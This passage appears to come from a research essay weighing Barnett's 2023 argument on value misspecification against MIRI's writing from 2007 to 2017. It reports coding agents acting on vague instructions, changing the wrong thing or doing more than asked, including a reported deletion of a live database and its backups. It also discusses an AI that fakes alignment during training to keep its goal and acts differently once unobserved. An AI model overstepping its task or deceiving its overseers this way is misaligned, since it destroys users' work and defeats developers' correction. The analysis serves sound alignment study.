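| Model | Full instructions | One detail missing | One missing, may ask | Two details missing | Two missing, may ask |
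|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |

The drop is partly by design, because half of these tasks were ones that agents had always failed in trial runs once the detail was removed. The more informative result is that agents that can ask for the missing detail make up much of the loss, though none gets back to 100%. Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause more trouble than leaving the detail out, because agents tended to assume they knew which file it was.

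Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made it harder for models to see when to ask. Each of their 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps, many of which become apparent only after work begins. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. Given all the information, four leading models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39% and GPT-5.4 completed 17%. On the programming tasks, the best model completed about one in ten.

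An agent can't pass these tasks without asking about every gap, so the scores mostly measure whether it asked. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps by asking, and GPT-5.4 resolved 23%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it improved on both types of task. The weakness may therefore not last long if developers work on it.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 server-maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each job was worded in 32 ways, from completely explicit to very vague, and the agents could act without anyone's approval. They changed the wrong thing, or did more than the job required, in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the model and the software around it. In many of the other runs they did nothing, so the figure was 56%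 to 68% among runs in which they acted. Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models might do better.

Safety depended most on how clearly the instruction identified its target. Of the runs in which agents acted, 68% were safe when the instruction named the exact object, compared with 9% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Agents acted almost as often on shared or live systems (64% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), although the possible damage was greater and a person would presumably be more careful. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test version of the system deleted the live database and its backups.

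These agents act on a guess about what the user meant, so they don't look much like the literal-minded machine of the old stories, but the guess is often wrong. Their guessing supports Barnett's claim that language models don't treat an instruction as an exact goal to pursue whatever the consequences. Their errors count against the broader claim that models do what their users mean, at least when the instruction lacks information that a sensible employee would ask for. The scores alone don't distinguish agents that missed a gap from agents that noticed it and went ahead. When Trinh and colleagues analysed failed runs, they found some agents that were confidently wrong and never detected a gap, and others that detected plenty of uncertainty and still made errors. "Cases where models knew the instruction and broke it" covers models that understand an instruction and still break it.

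### Grading Barnett's forecast

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett offered to bet that near-future systems would tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people, but he didn't specify a date or a test. His prediction came true in about two years for written descriptions of familiar situations. By 2025, models could predict American opinion of everyday behaviour better than nearly any participant's own rating did, and on short moral cases they now come close to matching an extra human annotator.

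Divisive cases don't count heavily against the 2023 argument, because it requires only ordinary human reliability, and an ordinary person also takes one side and knows little about norms in other countries. The overconfidence and the sensitivity to labels count more against it, because they affect how far anyone can rely on a particular score.

Part of the forecast remains untested. Barnett had in mind a model that could judge images and other input as well as text, but all these comparisons of moral judgement used written descriptions. Most asked about actions or manners rather than outcomes. The hundred ETHICS cases that do compare outcomes are short and mundane, so they provide little evidence of how a model would rate the results of a plan unlike anything in its training. People might be bad at that too. Barnett's forecast could then come true because a model matched people, even if its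 function was still not good enough to guide a powerful machine.

Barnett also predicted in the same post that near-future AIs would not "fail dramatically" on a task like filling a cauldron. The example comes from a 2017 talk by Soares on smarter-than-human AI, which borrows a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse sets a broom to fetch water and it floods the room. The server-maintenance results make this prediction harder to grade. Even when the instruction named the exact target, agents did more than necessary in 31% of the runs in which they acted, although some of those instructions were vague in other ways. Barnett still looks right on the narrow point, because the broom floods the room by following its one instruction literally, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong branch has usually guessed which one the user meant when it could have asked.

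## What the earlier writers said was hard

Barnett's argument assumes that MIRI's earlier writers thought a function matching human judgement would be hard to produce, and that they would have settled for one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all replied to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* by denying that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Barnett complained that he had explicitly agreed with them about that. The disputed texts date from 2007 to about 2017, and their writers did not always have the same difficulty in mind.

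### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, begins with an elderly woman trapped in a burning building. Her child uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but has a device called an Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine, and the user sets the probability that each outcome will make it reset time. The futures that survive are those that were fairly likely to begin with and seldom cause a reset. If an outcome $o$ has ordinary probability $P(o)$ and reset probability $r(o)$, the pump changes its probability to

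$$P'(o)=\frac{P(o)\,(1-r(o))}{\sum_{x}P(x)\,(1-r(x))}$$

In Yudkowsky's example, a coin has a 99% chance of causing a reset if it lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. If the coin is fair, the probability of getting heads without a reset is $0.5\times 0.01=0.005$, and the probability of getting tails without a reset is $0.5\times 0.99=0.495$. Tails is therefore 99 times as likely as heads when no reset occurs.

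The pump does not accept English, so the user holds up a photograph, lets the scanners pick out the mother's body, and sets the pump so that a reset is less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then lists other things the user cares about. For example, a rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that doesn't, and it is acceptable for the family dog to die fetching a fireman, but better if it lives. Each correction to the wish adds another of the user's judgements. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

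In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He pointed out that its central example contains no AI. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them. In his view this complexity matters because it affects how much people would have to get into a superintelligence's goals.

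Barnett reads Yudkowsky's essay as saying that the problem is getting all the judgements "you would make" into the wish. Yudkowsky says that those judgements are in the user's brain and that a finite message could describe them. Barnett infers that a function as good as the user's own judgement would have been good enough.

The essay does not support the popular version of the argument, because the pump has no beliefs about anyone and so cannot misunderstand them. But the pump also has no goals of its own to compete with the user's. It pursues whatever function the user enters, and the mother dies only because that function is wrong. The story therefore leaves out the problem of making a machine care, and Barnett is right that it illustrates how hard it is to specify a goal.

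Yudkowsky replied to Barnett in 2023 that complexity is one premise in a longer argument. He argued that getting anything into an AI's preferences is already hard, and that it becomes harder and more dangerous when the thing is complicated. The essay hints at this when it says that a safe genie must share the values behind the wish. When a commenter raised a similar point, Barnett answered that sharing values requires both a correct specification and a machine that adopts it.

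The essay also partly supports his second assumption, because its standard is the user's own judgement. But the user would have to judge every path the pump might take, including ones no person would think of.

### Teaching a machine what "good" means

Yudkowsky's essay "Magical Categories" (2008) supports Barnett's side better than most of the passages Barnett quoted, although Barnett's post doesn't cite it. The essay criticizes people who expect a machine to absorb a whole category from examples. In one story, possibly apocryphal, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that is good for people, and he thought that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data given to an AI early in its development can fully mark out a category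 such as "good". He writes that novices instead think the problem is to force an AI to do what we want.

The passage came up in 2022, a year before Barnett's post, in the comments on an essay by the researcher Katja Grace that gave counterarguments to the usual case for AI risk. Commenters were discussing Hibbard, whose dispute with Yudkowsky over smiling faces went back to 2006. One of them distinguished two ways a machine might learn human values. In the first, developers train a model to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then use that model as the utility function of a machine that is still weak. In the second, a powerful machine learns about human values as part of learning about the world. According to this commenter, Hibbard had proposed the first method, and Yudkowsky's prediction of tiny smiley faces was a claim that it would fail. "It knows but doesn't care"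 is an answer to people who expect the second method to be enough.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying they had explained almost every two weeks for a decade that the AI would know what people care about but wouldn't care. Someone else then quoted "Magical Categories" and pointed out that it seems to claim instead that the AI won't care because it won't know. If nobody can teach a machine goodness from labelled examples, it will search for plans that are high in something other than goodness.

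Yudkowsky's defender agreed that these were better quotations and that views might have changed between 2008 and 2013. The defender also thought that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AIs of 2022 picked up fuzzy human concepts. But the defender doubted that AIs would fully understand goodness while people could still change the AIs' goals, because human values change a lot when people reflect on them.

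Yudkowsky had made a related distinction in 2008, while arguing with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, in the comments under his essay. He expected an unfriendly AI to learn very accurately what people approve of, because it would need to predict them. This would include approval won by bribes and successful lies as well as by good deeds. The AI would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew the facts and had years to think, since nobody would do that thinking in time to affect its plans. But he suggested that the step from a predictive model of people to this idealized morality might be short enough for programmers to take.

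In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a powerful machine to predict well, and he expected training examples to be a poor way of conveying "good" to a young one. The second expectation concerns understanding as well as caring. Language models' success on ordinary moral cases counts against only part of it, because Yudkowsky wanted examples to mark out the category *fully*, and by "good" he meant the idealized version.

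The same essay mocks the idea of making a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves. The commenter who quoted it thought this looked wrong in hindsight, because the program AlphaZero learns roughly that way. The defender answered that such systems also search through possible moves. Somebody then quoted DeepMind's results for Go, in which a network that chose moves without search won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source program.

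### Knowing an intention and acting on it

Barnett reads Bensinger's 2013 essay as saying that the genie cares too much about the utility function it was given and maximizes it exactly. On this reading, the only thing the genie doesn't care about is what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the function. One commenter replied that, if so, the essay's title was pretty misleading. But Barnett is right about the mechanism, since in Bensinger's essay a mistake in the function destroys the programmers.

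It is harder to say how much importance Bensinger gave to writing the function, because in his account the programmers make the machine care by writing it. He also treated language as an obstacle. He wrote that giving a machine a grasp of meaning "may still be extraordinarily difficult", even if it is easier than giving it a grasp of what we prefer. He was talking about the seed AI, not the finished superintelligence. In a separate post, Yudkowsky listed five theses, including the complexity of value, and drew from them the lemma that making an AI friendly adds a large but limited amount of difficulty.

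Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) states MIRI's side clearly in chapter 8. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI may understand that its makers did not mean this, but its goal is happiness as the code defines it, not doing what they meant. No one in the 2023 dispute could cite this passage as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human intent.

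Bostrom called the problem of getting human values into a machine as its goals "value loading". The writer jdp describes this problem much as Barnett does, but does not draw an optimistic conclusion from a solution. In *jdp reviews iabied*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, jdp says the 2014 problem was to get something equivalent to a human perspective inside the machine and use it to constrain a superintelligent planner. Solving that would not solve alignment, jdp argues, because a general reward model also has to be competent in the fields it judges. The reviewer complains that many people have half-consciously concluded that alignment is mostly solved and have turned their attention elsewhere.

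Sotala (2015), responding to Loosemore's paper in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, also distinguished two difficulties. He agreed that no simple sentence captures human values and that getting an AI to understand them takes some work. But the same is true of any non-trivial concept, and he thought that if MIRI's side had claimed only this, there would presumably have been nothing to argue about. He took them to be saying that human values are hard in some way beyond the general difficulty of building AI. GPT-4 learned about values along with everything else in its training text, so it is good evidence about the difficulty values share with other concepts, but much weaker evidence about the additional one.

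MIRI's technical agenda describes both problems within a few sentences. MIRI issued the first version in 2014, and Barnett quotes one from 2017. Its example is a system for curing cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. The agenda warns that a system able to work out the intended goal won't necessarily pursue it, just as people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasant do not give up contraception. It then says that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". Bensinger and Barnett both quote the agenda accurately. Bensinger cites the first passage as proof that MIRI never thought the problem was that AI is bad at language, and Barnett cites the second as a description of value specification.

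The agenda then suggests that agents might learn human values from data, just as a system can learn to identify cats in pictures even though nobody can write a rule that does so. This weakens Barnett's case a little, because MIRI had already concluded, as he did in 2023, that AI must learn our values, though it still listed learning them as an open problem.

Soares's paper on value learning (2016) produced the sharpest disagreement over wording. In the abstract, he warns that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Soares pointed to this line in his reply to Barnett. He remembered using "value learning" for the problem of getting an AI to act towards value rather than something else, and never for getting it to understand. He said he hadn't chosen the name, and he suspected that many phrases he had meant in the first sense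 could also be read in the second.

Barnett quotes this sentence from the same paper: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Here somebody already has a model of a human, so the understanding is there, and the difficulty is turning it into preferences that a machine can use. That doesn't fit neatly under either understanding or caring, but it is very close to what Barnett means by value specification. "Safely" may imply a stricter requirement than his, but Soares's line from the abstract doesn't answer the point, because a paper can describe two difficulties.

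### The broom and the cauldron

In his 2016 talk, "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", Yudkowsky explains why he expects alignment to be hard with a fable about programmers who write the wrong utility function, which an AI then optimizes with disastrous results. Barnett takes this to mean that Yudkowsky saw specification as one of the main reasons for the difficulty, and he encourages sceptics to read the transcript. Yudkowsky did choose to present this reason to an audience, but we can't tell from the talk whether he privately ranked it first.

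Soares gave a more polished version of the talk in 2017, using the flooding broom scene from *Fantasia*, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he named was that the objective function Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cares about. Later he said he thought the critical work was mostly in "designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the function this process produces to the part of the machine that maximizes it.

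A commenter called dsj told MIRI's defenders that the cauldron stood for everyday tasks. According to dsj, MIRI had repeatedly said that nobody knew how to get a general AI to do such tasks without it wanting to take over the world. If GPT-4 is roughly a general AI, people who held that view ought to change their minds substantially.

A colleague who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on the write-ups answered that the broom was a toy problem in the theory of rational agents. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. Its expected score is 0.999. If another bucket would make it 99.95% sure, its expected score would rise to 0.9995. Nothing else affects the score, so the broom fetches the bucket. It keeps going as long as more water makes it even slightly more confident. Even for a job that sounds as small as filling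 a cauldron, it is surprisingly difficult to write a rule under which a powerful maximizer does the job and stops.

MIRI had hoped that someone would find this annoying enough to work out the missing mathematics. According to the colleague, they used a children's cartoon to signal that the problem was a toy, and never imagined that anyone would care when a neural network could fill a real bucket. Soares had also qualified the talk with phrases such as "sufficiently good at modeling their environment", so that it applied to powerful, strategic systems. Because the broom caused so much confusion, the colleague thought Yudkowsky's task of copying a strawberry would have been a better example. dsj thought this reply missed the point, which was about general AI, not buckets or neural networks.

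The colleague's account of the talk's purpose is believable, and the talk does contain the qualifications. They make GPT-4's good behaviour weaker evidence against the talk than dsj supposed, since GPT-4 was not a powerful strategic planner. But they don't account for the sentence about critical work. Soares distinguished learning the right function from getting the machine to maximize it, and he described both as critical. The talk supports Barnett's first assumption better than any other text he quotes.

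### A function for value itself

Bensinger answered Barnett quotation by quotation because he reasoned that readers who suspected MIRI of rewriting its history would not be convinced if its staff merely repeated that they had always believed something else. He began with the term "value identification", whose definition Barnett had taken from Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote many explanations of alignment. Bensinger pointed out that the Arbital page was a three-sentence stub. He couldn't tell whether its phrase "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" meant pinpointing them in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. A search of MIRI's site for "value identification" found nothing.

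Barnett said he meant an explicit function that people can consult. Bensinger replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem.

Barnett replied with another Arbital page, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. It is about fully updated deference, the worry that a machine which defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. The page describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". Such a function, it says, "probably solves the whole problem". The function could be a rule that works out human values from all the evidence, which would be shorter than a full description of them. But as of 2017, nobody had made a formal proposal that survived immediate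 criticism.

Bensinger's claim that MIRI never considered such a function important is hard to reconcile with this page. But the function the page describes is much more ambitious than Barnett's. It takes the physical state of the universe as input, whereas GPT-4 needs somebody to describe the outcome in words. Its output is what we truly value, while Barnett wanted what an ordinary person would say. The page's next paragraph mentions coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

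Barnett saw the mismatch and offered two interpretations. Either Yudkowsky thought a safe function had to be far better than human judgement, or he thought even the ordinary version was unsolved in 2017. Barnett preferred the second, because Yudkowsky has written that by "alignment" he does not mean perfect goals or the exact values of humanity, and that even getting an AI not to kill everyone is beyond current methods. One commenter who had read the whole thread thought the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett and most commenters meant what people say they value, while MIRI meant the result of the extrapolation.

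His best answer to this is that Yudkowsky had recommended first building limited systems, which Arbital calls "task AGIs" and describes as carrying out particular jobs rather than running the world. Barnett reads the Arbital page as showing that in 2015 Yudkowsky still expected it to be hard to convey even the values needed for limited jobs, though less hard than describing everything that matters. To answer MIRI's position from that period, Barnett therefore needs only a standard suited to limited jobs. GPT-4 was a clear improvement over earlier systems on such jobs, but the fully updated deference page doesn't provide that standard.

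### When understanding would arrive

Some of the disagreement was about when AIs would understand what people want. A commenter called gallabytes told Yudkowsky that everyone accepted his view of superintelligence and that the dispute was about the systems that come before it. Gallabytes said Yudkowsky had historically "very clearly" thought that AIs would not understand human concepts and preferences until they were superintelligent or very nearly so, and that this was a major part of the problem.

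Another reader asked where Yudkowsky had said this, and Barnett cited an exchange from 2010. Someone else had written that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and promised to try to remember the line.

In context, they are weaker evidence than they look. The writer was comparing AI with computer chess, which took a few decades to get from legal moves to beating grandmasters, and doubted that getting from English to control of the Earth would take that long. Chris van Merwijk, a commenter, observed that a prediction of "less than a few decades" has not yet failed. The exchange also has nothing to do with alignment. Barnett claimed only that it gave "some support" to gallabytes. Even that exasperated Bensinger, because a wrong guess about when language ability would arrive doesn't show that Yudkowsky considered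 language a major part of the alignment problem. Bensinger was fairly sure that if someone had told the Yudkowsky of 2008 that AI would master a good deal of language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky wouldn't have replied that this solved a major part of the problem.

Nobody can run that test, but the older texts give some idea of how much depended on the order of events. In "Magical Categories", the communication has to happen during the AI's childhood. Bensinger's programmers have to write the seed's goal before the seed can understand them. Bostrom warned that people can't put off value loading until the AI can easily grasp their intentions, since by then it will resist attempts to change its goals. None of these writers called late understanding a major part of the problem, so gallabytes overstated the case, but each used it to explain why developers couldn't simply rely on what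 the machine knows.

Bensinger said that GPT-4's early skill with language had changed some of MIRI's models of AI but had not made alignment look easier. He said it would have done so only if MIRI had believed that alignment looked hard largely because people were so bad at getting machines to handle language, and in that case it should be easy to find someone at MIRI saying so in the last 20 years. Nobody in the exchange produced such a statement. The closest is his own 2013 remark about the extraordinary difficulty of meaning, but he gave it as one of several reasons for not relying on commands in English.

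### The later reviews

In LessWrong's yearly review, where users reassess older posts, one reviewer of Barnett's post thought that nearly everyone in the field, not just MIRI, had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023, and that many had forgotten doing so. According to the reviewer, people in 2007 thought it would be impossible to safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient format. They thought a superintelligence could do it but would kill everyone. In the reviewer's view, a language model could do it by 2023 without killing everyone.

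The reviewer thought much of the early commentary was defensive and attacked Barnett for claims he hadn't made. They also called it implausible for Yudkowsky to deny that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a parable about AI. They argued that authors can misremember what they wrote over a decade ago, and that someone who read the essays in 2024 may have a more accurate picture of them than someone who read them in 2008. They added that if so many literate people had misread the essays, both at the time and since, Yudkowsky must have been a bad writer who attracted bad readers.

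The point about memory is fair, and it applies to everyone who was there. Yudkowsky's remark that an essay about AI would have used an AI as its example is also rather weak, since he discusses "higher levels of genie intelligence" in the same essay. But an essay can be a parable about AI without predicting that AI will fail to understand people, and the reviewer doesn't claim that this one makes that prediction. The reviewer also labelled the complaint about defensive readings as mostly feelings.

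Another commenter, Martin Randall, accepted that there had been a real change of view. But he thought Barnett's post dealt with only part of number 24 on Yudkowsky's published list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from AI, and that the rest of the list was still more than enough reason to expect AI to kill everyone.

### Four claims compared

None of the texts says that a superintelligence will fail to understand people. Bostrom, the technical agenda and Soares's abstract all say that understanding would not be enough, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that since 1996 he had not expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what a human will approve of. "Magical Categories" comes closest to the claim when it warns that examples can't fully convey what "good" means, but that warning is about an AI early in its development.

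MIRI's writers did say that a usable function would be hard to write. That difficulty is the whole subject of the Outcome Pump story, and Soares treats learning the function as critical work in his 2017 talk. Barnett's first assumption is therefore sound, and Bensinger was wrong to say that MIRI had never thought such a function important. Barnett's second assumption is only half right, because the 2007 essay appeals to the user's own judgement while the Arbital page requires much more. One commenter sensibly separated two claims. MIRI may once have thought it would be hard to get something as good as ChatGPT, the commenter wrote, and if so it should change its mind. But the commenter did not believe MIRI had ever thought that something that good would clearly be sufficient.

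The claim that it is hard to make a machine care appears in plain words by 2013, so MIRI did not invent it in response to GPT-4. It was less prominent in the talks. Tor Økland Barstad, a commenter, said MIRI had seemed to him to give outer alignment far more attention than inner alignment, and Bensinger agreed that MIRI should have been more explicit about the inner problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky and Soares would have recognized his account of their view as readily in 2016 as they would today. He also thought none of them had ever explained it particularly clearly. That would explain much of the confusion, but it also means Barnett was reasonable to go by what they published.

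The least accurate of the earlier expectations was that AI would be late to understand human intent. MIRI's writers expected this, several of their arguments relied on it, and Bensinger has said that the opposite happened.

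## Why learning what people want differs from wanting it

In October 2023 Yudkowsky replied to Barnett in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that getting a pattern into an AI's preferences is a different task from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that MIRI had only ever been talking about preferences. His claim about MIRI is too strong, since the Outcome Pump story and Soares's 2017 talk are both largely about finding the right function. But the distinction could still be correct, and if so, GPT-4's good judgement is weak evidence about how hard it is to make an AI care about what people want.

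### From complicated wishes to dangerous ones

Yudkowsky worried about the complexity of what developers must put into an AI's preferences. Putting anything there is already unreliable, and it is more dangerous when the thing has many parts than when it is a single yes-or-no fact.

Suppose training gets each part of a wish into an AI's preferences correctly 99% of the time. A wish with one part then succeeds 99% of the time, but a wish with 100 independent parts comes out entirely right with probability

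$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

Predicting all 100 parts perfectly doesn't improve this figure, because the errors happen when training shapes the AI's preferences. But the calculation depends heavily on the parts being independent. If the network already has one concept that covers most of them, as Pope and Herd hoped, training might build the whole concept into the preferences or miss it altogether, and the number of parts would matter much less.

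Yudkowsky compared good prediction to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need smooth bearings, but friction isn't the main obstacle to building it, so better bearings shouldn't make an engineer much more hopeful. Similarly, an AI has to represent human wishes before it can care about them, but he thought representing them was the easy part.

The comparison explains his position but gives no evidence for it. Physics rules out perpetual motion, whereas Yudkowsky called shaping preferences "theoretically hard", which is a weaker claim. Someone who thinks training can turn a concept into a motive would say that GPT-4 has supplied a missing part for a machine that can work. To answer this, MIRI's side needs to explain why preferences should be so much harder to instil than knowledge.

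### Reality "bites back" against false beliefs

Someone asked why it should be hard to get a model to acquire human values if it can already find them when asked. Another commenter defending MIRI's view answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences.

If the kitchen robot believes that the passports on the counter belong to a former tenant, it will predict that nobody will miss them. When the owner then searches the whole house for them, the robot learns from its failed prediction that its belief was wrong. But a robot that knows whose passports they are and values only bare counters will predict the search correctly. Its prediction was accurate and its counters are bare, so nothing it observes gives it a reason to change its goal.

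According to the defender, an AI that reasons too badly to understand human psychology will probably also make large mistakes in biochemistry and economics, so training on almost any wide range of subjects will push it towards better reasoning. But caring less about human welfare doesn't make an AI worse at astrophysics. Developers therefore get an understanding of people almost as a by-product of general competence, but have to aim at good preferences directly.

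The defender used macroeconomics as an example. If developers give an AI sound habits of reasoning and some basic knowledge, it can work out an accurate picture of the world economy without being given every fact. But this won't make the AI *value* some complicated state of the economy, because it can reason perfectly about an economy without wanting it to be any particular way.

The questioner suspected that this view implied a strange kind of moral realism, in which a superintelligence rejects human values because it has discovered better ones. The defender denied this. Like Bensinger's seed AI, an agent generally judges a change of goals by the goals it already has. It would refuse a pill that replaced those goals, but that wouldn't imply it had discovered anything about morality.

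Thoth Hermes, another commenter, thought some bad preferences do harm whoever holds them. Someone who feels no pain will get worse burns from a hot stove, and neighbours may destroy or modify an agent whose goals threaten them. This is true, but the risk of such harm mostly creates pressure to stay intact and to behave acceptably while others can retaliate, and an AI with a bad goal could learn to do both.

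### Diamonds and digits of pi

The commenter 1a3orn objected that the asymmetry depends entirely on how developers train the AI. If half the training examples reward good conduct and the other half reward accurate beliefs, training corrects both kinds of mistake equally strongly, and we should expect the AI to learn to act in ways people like.

The defender replied with a thought experiment about developers who want a smarter-than-human AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. The developers can reward the AI for making diamonds, but it might end up with an unrelated goal, to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It might also believe that making diamonds will serve this goal, perhaps because it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. It would then make diamonds, and training would reward it for doing so.

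Here is a version with numbers. In each round of training, an AI can make ten diamonds, or it can make three and use the remaining time to calculate a thousand digits of pi. An AI that values diamonds makes ten. An AI that values digits expects that its developers will leave its goal alone with probability 0.9 if it makes ten diamonds, but only 0.1 if it makes three. If they do leave it alone, it expects to calculate a billion more digits later. Making ten diamonds is therefore worth

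$$0.9\times 10^{9}=900{,}000{,}000$$

digits, while making three is worth

$$0.1\times 10^{9}+1{,}000=100{,}001{,}000$$

The AI that values digits makes ten diamonds too. Both AIs earn the same reward in every round, so training has no basis for favouring either one. Experience doesn't contradict the second AI's belief either, because the belief is true as long as the developers are in control. The two AIs start to behave differently only when nobody can change their goals any more.

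This is a good answer to the claim that rewarding an AI's behavior is enough to determine its goal, but it doesn't show that an AI is likely to end up wanting digits of pi. The AI in the example already has a long-term goal, knows that developers may change it, and plans around them. The example doesn't explain how an ordinary network would get to that point. An AI that simply values diamonds also doesn't need to reason about its developers, which might make it easier to produce through training.

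A further comment in the thread addressed what decides the matter when several goals fit the training equally well. The answer depends on the training method's *inductive biases*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that would score the same. Suppose these biases favour simplicity. Let $W$ be the network's model of the world, and let $K(g\mid W)$ be the number of bits needed to pick out goal $g$ using the concepts in that model. Under a standard simplicity rule, the relative probability of two goals that earn the same rewards is

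$$\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}=2^{K(g_2\mid W)-K(g_1\mid W)}$$

If human values take 30 bits to specify and a rival goal takes 25, the rival is $2^5=32$ times as likely. A network that understands the world better may need only 12 bits for human values and 7 for the rival. Human values are then much easier to specify, but the rival is still 32 times as likely. On this account, GPT-4's good concepts are encouraging only if they simplify human values more than they simplify the alternatives.

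The same commenter added that a huge number of long-term goals, like the pi goal, would lead an AI to play along in training. Even if each is unlikely, together they could be more likely than the goals developers want. The commenter did think the success of language models suggested that a pure goal of prediction might be fairly simple, since prediction seems easier to pick out than human values. But the commenter was unsure whether a prediction goal is simpler than a deceptive one.

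Nobody has measured these lengths for a real network, and the numbers above are invented. Barnett's case for optimism still has a gap, because a concept can become easier to find without becoming more likely to end up as the goal. "Whether a model that can state human values makes alignment easier" covers the separate proposal to give an AI a short instruction to consult a language model about what is good.

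### Rewarding conduct as precisely as prediction

In the diamond comment, the defender also argued that things that make an AI better at some Atari games tend to make it better at others, but don't make it care more about diamonds. The defender added that an AI with half the capabilities it needs will tend to want the rest, but if training instils only half of a goal, such as liking carbon atoms, nothing pushes the AI to acquire the other half.

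1a3orn was unconvinced, and complained that MIRI's side never said which training method would produce such tendencies. Developers control every adjustment that training makes. In 1a3orn's view, an AI acquires "wants" only from the behaviour they reinforce, and they can make that reinforcement as sensitive to human morality as they like. 1a3orn thought that not hurling coffee across the kitchen at someone who asks for a cup is the same kind of behaviour as not killing everyone when asked for a cure for cancer, so training an AI to do one should help teach it the other.

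MIRI's defender had already noted a limit to this control, since developers can't give an AI a bad mark for destroying the world if nobody is left to give it. 1a3orn had also guessed at a more general version of the reply, in which solving hard problems takes an AI into situations its training examples don't cover, and some of those situations will reveal that it has learned to want the wrong thing.

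Developers control the rewards, but the network's behaviour in new situations depends on what it learned from them. If it learned to care about the person who wants coffee, it will probably care about the cancer patient too. If it learned to avoid whatever its raters would mark down, its good behaviour will carry over only as long as it expects raters to see the result. 1a3orn's reply makes the first outcome plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

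1a3orn also rejected the claim that an AI with half a set of values is under no pressure to learn the rest. 1a3orn argued that as an AI improves, its remaining mistakes become more specific, and so do the corrections. An AI that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that it is all right to lie to Nazis, will get a low score when that exception comes up. 1a3orn compared this to a simulated robot that learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk cleanly.

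This seems right as an account of conduct, and it weakens the defender's comparison with carbon atoms. But the example of pi still applies. An AI that makes diamonds only to keep its developers happy will also learn the exception about Nazis, because it has reason to find out exactly what they reward. More detailed corrections teach it more about the raters' standards without necessarily changing why it meets them.

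Corrections to an AI's conduct also depend on someone noticing the mistake. If an AI forecasts next month's wheat price, the actual price will eventually show whether the forecast was right, even if no rater could have judged the reasoning behind it. If the AI proposes a reform of the wheat market and a rater has to judge whether it would be good for people, the correction can be no better than the rater's understanding. For plans that raters can follow, developers may be able to correct conduct about as precisely as prediction. When raters can't follow a plan, their ratings become less reliable, but forecasts can still be checked against what happens. This asymmetry is narrower than the one MIRI's defender described, but 1a3orn's objection doesn't remove it.

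### When predicting the answer is giving it

All of these arguments rely on a distinction between an AI's predictions and its preferences. One commenter doubted that this distinction holds for GPT-4. A tuned model that assigns high probability to a helpful reply will usually give that reply. The commenter argued that in such a system, "predicting" and "fulfilling" people's preferences are, in a sense, basically the same thing.

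The commenter thought people weren't so different, since much of a child's moral education consists of learning to predict how others will react and letting those predictions guide their behavior. If GPT-4 can do something similar fairly easily, alignment looks easier than expected. The commenter granted that a superintelligent AI might generalize from its training differently than most people would, but added that a superintelligent human might also reach different moral conclusions.

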